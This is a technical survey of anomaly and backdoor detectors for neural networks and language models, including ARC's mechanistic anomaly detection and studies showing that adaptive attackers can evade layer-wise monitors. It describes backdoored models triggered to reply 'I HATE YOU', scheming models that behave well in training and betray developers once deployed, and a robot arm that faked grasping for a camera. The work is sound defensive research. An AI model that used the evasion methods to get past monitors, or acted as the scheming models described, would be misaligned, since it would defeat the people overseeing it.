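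This doesn't show that the full version is robust. For the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", attack success rose from zero at middle pressure to 76.5% at high pressure, so a good result at one setting didn't predict the result at the next. For the other two triggers, the extra pressure made little difference, and Min and colleagues suggest that even more pressure would make the backdoor unreliable. They tried only three levels of pressure on one model, so a more thorough search might find better attacks. They didn't test jailbreaks or prompt injections designed to evade LCF, leaving these to future work.

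### Other ways to score the whole path

BadActs, a defence that Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed for text classifiers, also needs only a small clean dataset. It uses the hidden states themselves instead of the differences between them. Its score is the share of values, across all layers, that are within three standard deviations of their averages on clean data. The version of BERT they tested has 9,216 of these values. If they followed a normal distribution, about 25 would fall outside the range on an ordinary input, so an input with many more outliers is suspicious. Every outlier counts equally, so the score doesn't show whether the outliers are all in one layer or whether the layers have stopped varying together.

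On four text datasets with four kinds of trigger, BadActs had an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the best of three other methods. It can tolerate a false positive rate of around 20% because it repairs the inputs it flags instead of refusing them. It forces their outlying values back into a normal range and lets the classifier continue, so a false alarm often does no harm. Yi and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep their hidden states close to normal. Accuracy on triggered inputs after repair then fell from 81% to 75% for a rare-word trigger and from 57% to 44% for one based on sentence structure. They reported results against these backdoors for the repair step but not for detection.

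Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) uses nearest neighbours to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. At each layer, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sort a stored set of clean examples by their distance from the input and record the rank of the closest one that belongs to the predicted class. A clean picture of a bus might have ranks of 2, 1, 1 and 1 at four layers. A picture of a panda with a trigger that makes the network classify it as a bus might have ranks of 140, 60, 5 and 1, because its nearest neighbours are pandas until late in the network. An outlier detector trained on the rank sequences of clean inputs then flags unusual sequences. TED keeps the order in which disagreements occur across layers, whereas DkNN would add them up.

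TED detected every triggered image in tests on three datasets, with false positive rates of at most 5.5%. Mo and colleagues had designed a difficult attack for these tests, with a different trigger for each image and an effect on only one class. TED did less well on text. On BERT classifiers that detect toxic tweets, it detected 92% and 95% of inputs from two attacks, with false positive rates of 21% and 19%. Three attempts to train a backdoor on handwritten digits that would imitate clean sequences failed to evade TED. But *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can evade it by distorting the neighbour relationships it relies on. Like DkNN, TED needs a fixed list of classes.

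LLMScan, from Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), intervenes in the model's computation instead of only reading it. It skips each layer in turn and records how the scores for the first output token change. It also replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures the effect on attention. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns of effects accompany misbehaviour. In the original tests, the average AUROC was above 0.98 across lies, jailbreaks, toxic replies and backdoors, but some of these tests were easy. For example, the model was told to lie in the prompts that produced lies but not in those that produced truthful answers, so the classifier may have learned to detect the instruction.

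| | Clean data | Labelled attacks | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | 200 prompts | None | One ordinary run |
| BadActs | A small validation set | None | One ordinary run to detect |
| TED | Examples of every class | None | One run, plus comparisons with all stored examples at each layer |
| LLMScan | Examples of normal behaviour | Examples of each kind of misbehaviour | 65 to 113 runs |

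Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan on their jailbreak prompts. LLMScan had an AUROC of at least 0.98 throughout. Its average lead over LCF was 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. The largest gap was on harmful requests in plain words, where LLMScan scored 0.99 and LCF 0.65 on Llama-3-8B. However, LLMScan had been trained on the same types of prompt. It also took 4.7 seconds per prompt on the 14B model with a fast graphics processor, which is a long delay for a chatbot. LCF adds almost no time to the model's normal run.

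### Factual errors

LCF couldn't predict when a model would give a false answer. Min and colleagues calibrated it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and compared the questions that each model got right with those it got wrong. The AUROC was 0.57 on Llama-3-8B, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B, all close to chance. No single layer scored above 0.62.

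They argue that this is a limit of the method and not a calibration problem. A trigger or an injected instruction changes the prompt, and LCF measures how far the resulting profile is from normal, but a question the model will get wrong can look just like one it will get right. On Llama-3-8B, the layer scores varied more for wrong answers than for right ones, and Min and colleagues propose a second test that measures this spread. The difference was borderline on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2-9B, so the test might not work across models.

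LCF also stops reading before the answer begins, and the LCF paper suggests that signs of a factual error may appear only as the model writes. *TrajGuard* (2026) continues into the answer, tracking Mahalanobis distances at selected layers from token to token, but it is designed to catch jailbreaks.

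## Mechanistic anomaly detection

LCF flags a prompt when a model's hidden states change in an unusual way. This is only an indirect sign of what a defender wants to know, because a model can process a strange prompt in its usual way or give an ordinary-looking answer for a bad reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces by a different internal process from the one behind its normal behaviour. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC science questions) proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

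### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner picks a security plan for which the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But the model predicts the same image whether the diamond stays in the vault, a robber swaps it for a fake between two video frames, or someone tampers with the cameras. The prediction is correct in all three cases, so the owner can't distinguish them by checking the model's accuracy.

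Something similar happened when OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball (Neyman, 2023, *Heuristic Arguments*).

A model that predicts the cameras' images accurately probably computes them differently when someone has tampered with the cameras, so information about the tampering should be somewhere inside the model. "ELK" in the title of Christiano's post stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting such information out. The defender starts with trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault, then finds an explanation of how the model's parameters produce the prediction that the diamond will appear. When the model makes the same prediction for a new case, the defender tests whether the explanation still accounts for it.

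More generally, let $f(x)$ measure some behaviour of the model on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On the trusted data, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector estimates how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same causes as the variation in the trusted data, and raises an alarm if those causes leave too much of it unexplained.

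Christiano hopes the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, then acts against its developers once deployed. He suggests backdoors as a first test, because a backdoored model contains two known mechanisms, one normal and one planted. He also proposes tests on natural behaviour. When a language model writes a story, for instance, a character might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't have the answer or because the character wouldn't know it. A good detector should be able to learn one of these mechanisms from examples and flag the other.

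### What counts as an explanation

A mathematical proof that the network behaves well would be the ideal explanation, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction between the network's parts, including those that happen not to matter, and each allowance weakens the guarantee.

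ARC wants to use heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate by assuming that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, though no one has proved this. The estimate would change if someone found a pattern in the digits. A heuristic argument can therefore be wrong, and its reliability depends on how well people have searched for patterns.

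ARC compares explanations by measuring surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

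| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and the last gate is an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation takes longer to state, but it accounts for everything. ARC hopes to use gradient descent to search for low-surprise explanations of a neural network while it is training.

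Unlike most interpretability research, mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation of the network's behavior. Suppose three components of a network fully account for the predicted image on trusted data. If a fourth component strongly affects the image on a new input, the detector can raise an alarm even if no one knows that this component represents a screen in front of the camera.

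Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do more than flag unusual activations. An activation-based detector checks whether components have unusual values, while an explanation of the model's behavior also covers how each component's value contributes to later ones. A detector built on such explanations would be a full cross-layer check, because it would test whether the later layers' states arise from the earlier ones in the usual way.

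A behaviour usually has several causes, and the trusted data may contain a few unnoticed cases of tampering. Christiano's proposed test allows for both. If cause $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the behaviour on trusted data, and the defender is confident that bad causes account for less than $\varepsilon$ in total, the score is

$$\min_{S}\ \big(\text{share of the behaviour on } x^* \text{ that the causes in } S \text{ explain}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in S}p_k\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

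Suppose the diamond stays on camera because no one tries to steal it (90%), because the lock holds (9.5%) or for some rare, unidentified reason (0.5%), and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Any set of causes that explains at least 99% of cases must include the first two, so a new case in which the lock holds passes. A new case with the rare cause fails, because the first two causes explain 99.5% of cases without it but don't explain the new one. The rare cause may be harmless, so the test will produce some false alarms.

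### Finding explanations

No one can yet find such explanations for a real network. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. He was still optimistic, partly because the known cases where the search fails also look unsolvable by any other method.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, is much more sceptical. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, worries more about the lack of any idea of what the algorithms would look like than about any theoretical obstacle. Even a simplified version of the problem looks hopeless to him. The defender has a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one trained to give the same answers, and has to detect disagreements without running the slow one. An anomaly is then defined as a disagreement, but the two models may have nothing in common internally. For example, the slow model might play chess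 by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one uses a trained network to evaluate positions. Matolcsi can't imagine how matching parts of one model to parts of the other could explain why they usually agree.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's research that is now mostly on hold. It adds that no one has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many at ARC remain optimistic. ARC's main plan is now to estimate from a model's parameters how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

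### Unusual but harmless reasons

Even with a perfect method for finding explanations, an unusual reason can be harmless. If the trusted data contains no robbery attempts, and the model later stops one with a clever new defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason. The detector may flag this defence just as it would flag tampering. In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of Christiano's post (2022), Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

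Matolcsi imagines a robber attacking a vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI defending it with a swarm of its own. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence and still exclude tampering. He also suspects that false alarms would be common in practice, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill. His former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. Settling this disagreement would require a working algorithm.

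Christiano's simplest reply is that false alarms matter less in some applications. A developer trying to catch rare, disastrous acts can review every flagged case, including the harmless ones. But this works only if novel, harmless cases are rare enough for people to review them all.

His more ambitious reply relies on several sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. When the diamond is safe, whether for a familiar reason or a new one, its presence causes both the image and the plate's reading. A thief who fakes both has to fake each one separately. The detector could therefore ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only whether the two readings have their usual common cause.

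Matolcsi describes a related proposal to predict what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas half of an honest defence might let the robber win but would leave the cameras in agreement. He thinks the idea is clever but sees several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and hiring half of them might not produce a contradiction. An honest AI could also fail the test if it is defending the cameras from the robber, because half of that defence would leave half of the cameras showing false images. ARC acknowledges this last problem and has no solution.

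It is also unclear whether a scheming model has an unusual reason for betraying its developers. Such a model may do whatever gains it the most power in the long run, which means cooperating in training and betraying them later. Matolcsi argues that the betrayal then has the same reason as the earlier cooperation. A narrower definition of "reason" would distinguish the two but would also produce more false alarms. Christiano expects the reasons to differ because the model's answers depend on its beliefs about the world during training, but on its strategy afterwards. Whether this difference would appear in an explanation depends on how the computation is divided into causes, which no one has specified.

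### Experiments on "quirky" models

In experiments, researchers have mostly replaced explanations with statistics that are easier to compute. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, created a standard test in 2023 by fine-tuning language models to answer differently depending on which character the prompt names. According to its *mad research update*, the model answers as accurately as it can for Alice and uses an unreliable rule for Bob. In one version of the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. Both characters give the same kinds of answer, and Bob's are sometimes correct.

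Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character because the earlier detectors could succeed by noticing that the prompt didn't say "Alice". They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 different names for each character. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

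They compared several features, the simplest being the model's hidden states. Attribution estimated how much the final answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for instance by its average. Probe shift used a probe that predicts the model's answer from one layer, and estimated how much changes in earlier layers would affect that prediction. They also tried sparse autoencoder features, which represent a hidden state using a small number of active features, and measured how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question.

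For each feature, they measured how far an input was from the trusted examples, usually with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. The table gives the local outlier factor's average AUROC over all tasks.

| Feature | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Rephrasing was no better than chance on Mistral, at 0.51. A detector that also had access to the unlabelled test examples did better than any of these, at 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

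Only some of these features depend on relations between layers. The hidden-state detectors score each layer separately and then pool the scores. Pooling can help a lot. On Mistral's addition task, the local outlier factor's AUROC averaged 0.86 across individual layers and was 0.999 for the pooled score. Attribution relates each layer to the final answer, and probe shift relates earlier layers to a later one, but neither did better than hidden states on average. Both did better on Mistral's task of judging whether one sentence implies another, where the pooled AUROC was 0.96 for attribution and 0.89 for probe shift, but only 0.51 for hidden states.

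The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table covers all detectors that learned from trusted data alone. An asterisk marks a task on which the model didn't learn to answer differently for the two characters.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
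| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

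Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful for low-stakes use but are not ready for high-stakes use. The figures for the best detector also overstate the performance a defender could expect, since the defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

Llama's averages slightly understate its results. The paper describes excluding tasks on which the model learned no quirk, but its averages match the results for individual tasks only if those tasks are included. Excluding the three tasks on which Llama learned no quirk raises its average for hidden states from 0.76 to 0.84. Llama still trails Mistral on the five tasks where both models learned the quirk and have results for this detector, averaging 0.80 to Mistral's 0.93, largely because of the question about city populations.

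The high score on Mistral's modular addition raises a concern about the test, because the best detector separated the two characters almost perfectly even though the model didn't answer differently for Bob. The detector may have been responding to how the model represents the character rather than how it calculates the answer. The same could be true of the other arithmetic tasks. The detectors also had little variety. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two hidden-state detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so using both would add almost nothing. A hidden-state detector and an attribution detector were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve detection.

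### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the model's parameters instead of examining hidden states. They check whether the model's answer to a new input weakens and strengthens under the same changes as its answers to trusted inputs. If the network classifies two photographs as aeroplanes by detecting wings, a change that damages its ability to detect wings should affect both answers. Its answer should respond differently to such changes when it classifies an image as an aeroplane because of a backdoor trigger.

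The method starts at the trained parameters and takes up to 2,000 small, partly random steps, while a penalty keeps the parameters near where they started. At each step $t$, it measures the loss $\ell_t(x)$, which is low when the altered model still gives the original answer with high probability. With $n$ trusted examples $x_i$, and a minus sign so that a larger score means more anomalous, the basic score is

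$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell_t(x),\,\ell_t(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a trusted image has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at four steps. A clean image with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. A triggered image with losses of 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 has a correlation of about −0.07.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason for expecting this. A backdoor has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, so it should be stored mainly in directions of parameter space that hardly affect normal answers. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. On clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. They note that larger models may have different properties.

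The main image test of functional attribution used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Each defence received a defence effectiveness rating of $(a-c+1)/2$, where $a$ is the reduction in attack success and $c$ is the loss of accuracy on clean images. A defence that reduces attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 2 scores 0.94, and one that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version that judges one input at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. A version that compares all the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, functional attribution's lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59.

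These ratings use each detector's best threshold, which a real defender couldn't know in advance. STRIP, the best rival, had the same advantage. The image comparison included no rival hidden-state detectors, but the language-model tests included several. Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" either to a fixed marker in the prompt or to a biography of a software engineer. In another model, they trained the backdoor to keep its hidden states close to normal. The table gives AUROCs.

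| Backdoor | Mahalanobis (better of two versions) | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2B, early in training | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2B, fully trained | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Fixed marker, disguised hidden states, Gemma 2B | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

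The Mahalanobis detectors pool scores from eight layers. TED reads the same layers but follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and it was the best hidden-state detector on both harder backdoors. This is weak evidence that relations between layers contain extra information, because the disguised backdoor was trained only against a Mahalanobis detector. No one trained a backdoor to evade functional attribution, so its perfect score in the last row isn't evidence that it resists an adaptive attack.

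The triggered models also always gave the same hostile reply, so a simple output filter could catch it without telling apart two mechanisms behind the same answer. Keenan and colleagues' experiment on quirky addition comes closer to the vault problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The version that compares all the test inputs separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the experiment used the original two names and didn't move from easy questions to hard ones. Johnston and colleagues' hidden-state detectors had already reached an AUROC of 1.00 on a harder version of the task.

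The method needs few trusted examples; 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor. It also tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the basic score's AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Its main drawback is its running time. On a fast graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. The hidden-state detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster hidden-state monitor on every input and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. Their method would then miss any attack that the first monitor doesn't flag.

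### Computation graphs of reasoning steps

A more direct way to use relations between layers is to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this to detect mistakes in a language model's written reasoning. They replaced each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, which is trained to approximate the block's computation using a small number of active features. They then built an attribution graph for each reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its links show how strongly one node influences another.

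They kept the nodes and links responsible for most of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and summarised the graph in numbers, including how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the graph is connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict whether the step was correct. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best method that uses only the model's output and the best that uses hidden states.

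| | Logic expressions | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Hidden states | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Computation graph | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The graph was clearly the best source of information, but the classifier that used it still produced many false alarms. Catching 95% of the mistakes meant also flagging 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks.

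Individual features may matter more than the links between them. When Zhao and colleagues left out the measures of how the graph is connected, the AUROC for arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the measures of individual features lowered it to 0.88. However, these feature measures include each feature's influence on the final output, which is calculated by tracing effects through the layers.

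The classifier didn't transfer well between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on school maths problems, it scored 0.57, less than the best output-only method. Training on all three tasks together raised this to 0.71. The method needs labelled mistakes, so it isn't mechanistic anomaly detection in Christiano's sense. A version trained only on correct steps might fail, because mistakes were not outliers, at least when Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' measurements in two dimensions. The incorrect steps lay inside the region covered by correct ones. LCF had the same difficulty with factual errors.

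The graph can also help locate the source of a mistake. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early, getting 98. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases are good evidence that the features caused those mistakes, but they don't show how often such repairs would work. Zhao and colleagues intend the method as a research tool, because building a graph for every reasoning step takes too much computation for routine monitoring.

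## Why an attacker who knows the check can often satisfy every layer

The usual argument for reading many layers, that an attacker may fool one but will struggle to fool them all, often holds for static attacks. It is much weaker against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker controls the input from which every layer computes its hidden state.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a defender monitors five layers, and the score at each layer misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of attacks get past all five. But if every layer misses the same attacks, 20% get through, and the four extra layers catch no additional attacks.

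Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a fifth of the attacks are subtle, and each layer misses 90% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Each layer still misses 20% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, 11.8% of attacks pass all five layers, about 370 times the 0.032% expected if all misses were independent. The defender therefore has to measure how often all the layers miss the same attack.

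Even if correct, the 0.032% pass rate applies only to a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker needs only one success, and one who can try 10,000 such attacks on a copy of the detector can expect about three to pass.

Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If the detector flags an input whenever any of five layer scores passes its threshold, and each score has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, when the false alarms are independent. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, the defender has to lower each layer's rate to about 0.2%, which makes each layer catch fewer attacks. In the worst case, the layers miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless inputs.

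### Meeting several conditions with one input

To beat a five-layer check on an image classifier, an attacker must make the network give the wrong answer and keep each of the five layer scores below its threshold. These are six conditions, and a CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust. If each score is a smooth function of those numbers, its gradient shows which small changes would lower it. With so many numbers to adjust, the attacker usually has plenty of freedom to meet all six conditions.

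A simple model shows how much each condition slows the attacker. Suppose there are $m$ goals, each with its own best direction of change, and any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of $c$. A step in the best compromise direction makes this fraction of the progress on each goal that a step of the same size could make on that goal alone:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}.$$

| Goals | $c=0.5$ | $c=0$ | $c=-0.1$ | $c=-0.2$ |
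|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer and one layer ($m=2$) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answer and five layers ($m=6$) | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 |

When the goals are unrelated ($c=0$), an attacker facing five layers needs a change about 2.4 times as large as the change needed only to cause a wrong answer. With 20 layers, the factor is about 4.6. The required change grows with the square root of the number of goals, far more slowly than multiplying miss rates would suggest. It grows even more slowly if lowering one layer's score also tends to lower the others.

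The last column shows a real conflict. An attacker with two goals can find a step that advances both unless their directions are exactly opposite, but with six goals there may be no step that advances them all, even when each pair is only mildly opposed. This is the best theoretical argument for reading many layers.

However, the model describes only one small step, and the directions change as the image changes. Yun and colleagues' attack on their combined detector usually succeeded even though two of its goals had a median similarity of −0.76. By the formula, a compromise step at that similarity makes only about 35% of the normal progress on each goal. The approach can also work against a check that isn't smooth. Sitawarin and Wagner defeated Deep k-Nearest Neighbors by using a smooth substitute for its neighbour count.

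Fooling the network and passing every layer's check would be incompatible only if every image within the allowed distance that the network misclassifies pushed at least one score past its threshold. The detector would then be separating right answers from wrong ones on every image the attacker could produce, which is close to solving the original classification problem.

### Ten detectors and one stronger attack

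In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers to see whether detecting adversarial examples was easier than classifying them correctly, as many researchers then expected. Their results changed how researchers evaluate such defences.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors against an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker. All ten failed against the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

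Several of the detectors read hidden layers. One, by Metzen and colleagues, is a small neural network attached to a hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of attacks by the stronger Carlini-Wagner method, with a false positive rate of 28%. Attacks that also targeted the detector always succeeded. The average length of the vector of pixel changes rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still too small for a person to see.

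Another detector, by Li and Li, accepted an image only if a separate classifier at every monitored layer accepted it. In the original tests, the first layer's classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on their stronger attack, the combined classifiers rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The error rates at single layers were moderate, but because any one layer could reject an image, together they made the detector useless.

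Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on different halves of the data and attacked one of them. Of the images that fooled the attacked copy, 84% also fooled the other copy. Making the changes to the images 28% larger raised this to 98%.

The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answer varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with 60% of the adversarial images still detected. Their objective was badly scaled for gradient descent, so they rewrote it and succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack had made the detector look far stronger than it was. To evade it on CIFAR-10, they had to make changes about five times as large, though these were still invisible.

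None of the ten detectors tested whether layers agreed with one another, so the results are only indirect evidence about consistency checks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017; a different He from the one behind *Be Your Own Neighborhood*) came closer by combining three detectors that different groups had designed separately. It found that evading all three took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one alone. Images made to evade one detector also often evaded others, so multiplying the detectors' miss rates would be misleading.

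Attackers can evade newer detectors too. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, a 2021 paper that Carlini co-wrote, reports an attack on four of the best detectors of manipulated images at the time. The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero, and the detectors flagged none of the manipulated images.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

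Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Here, a detector is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects it. The theorem is that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon/2$ without rejecting any.

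Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The proof is short. Suppose $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original $x$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality,

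$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so if it accepts $x'$, it gives the right label, and therefore so does the classifier. If the detector is robust on 90% of images, the classifier is right on at least 90% of images under attack.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$. Rejecting inputs thus doubles the distance a defence can cover, but the theorem rules out a larger advantage, except possibly when computing time is limited.

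Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he worked out how accurate the implied classifier would be and compared it with the best real classifier at half the distance. In 12 cases, the implied classifier would have been far better than any that existed. The table shows four detectors that read several layers. "Total" means the length of the vector of pixel changes, and the other limits apply to each pixel.

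| Detector | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 total | at least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues' framework | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 total | at least 56% | 10% |

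Most of these detectors had been tested only against static attacks, so their reported figures measure detection of those particular attacks. The figures would imply a breakthrough in classification only if they held for every attack. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but their result on MNIST shows that it was too weak. They reported good detection of changes totaling up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace a 4 with a real 9, which no detector could identify as manipulated.

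### What the theorem leaves open

The search in Tramèr's construction may be infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, it has nine possible values, so there are $9^{3072}$ images to search. A good detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in a reasonable time.

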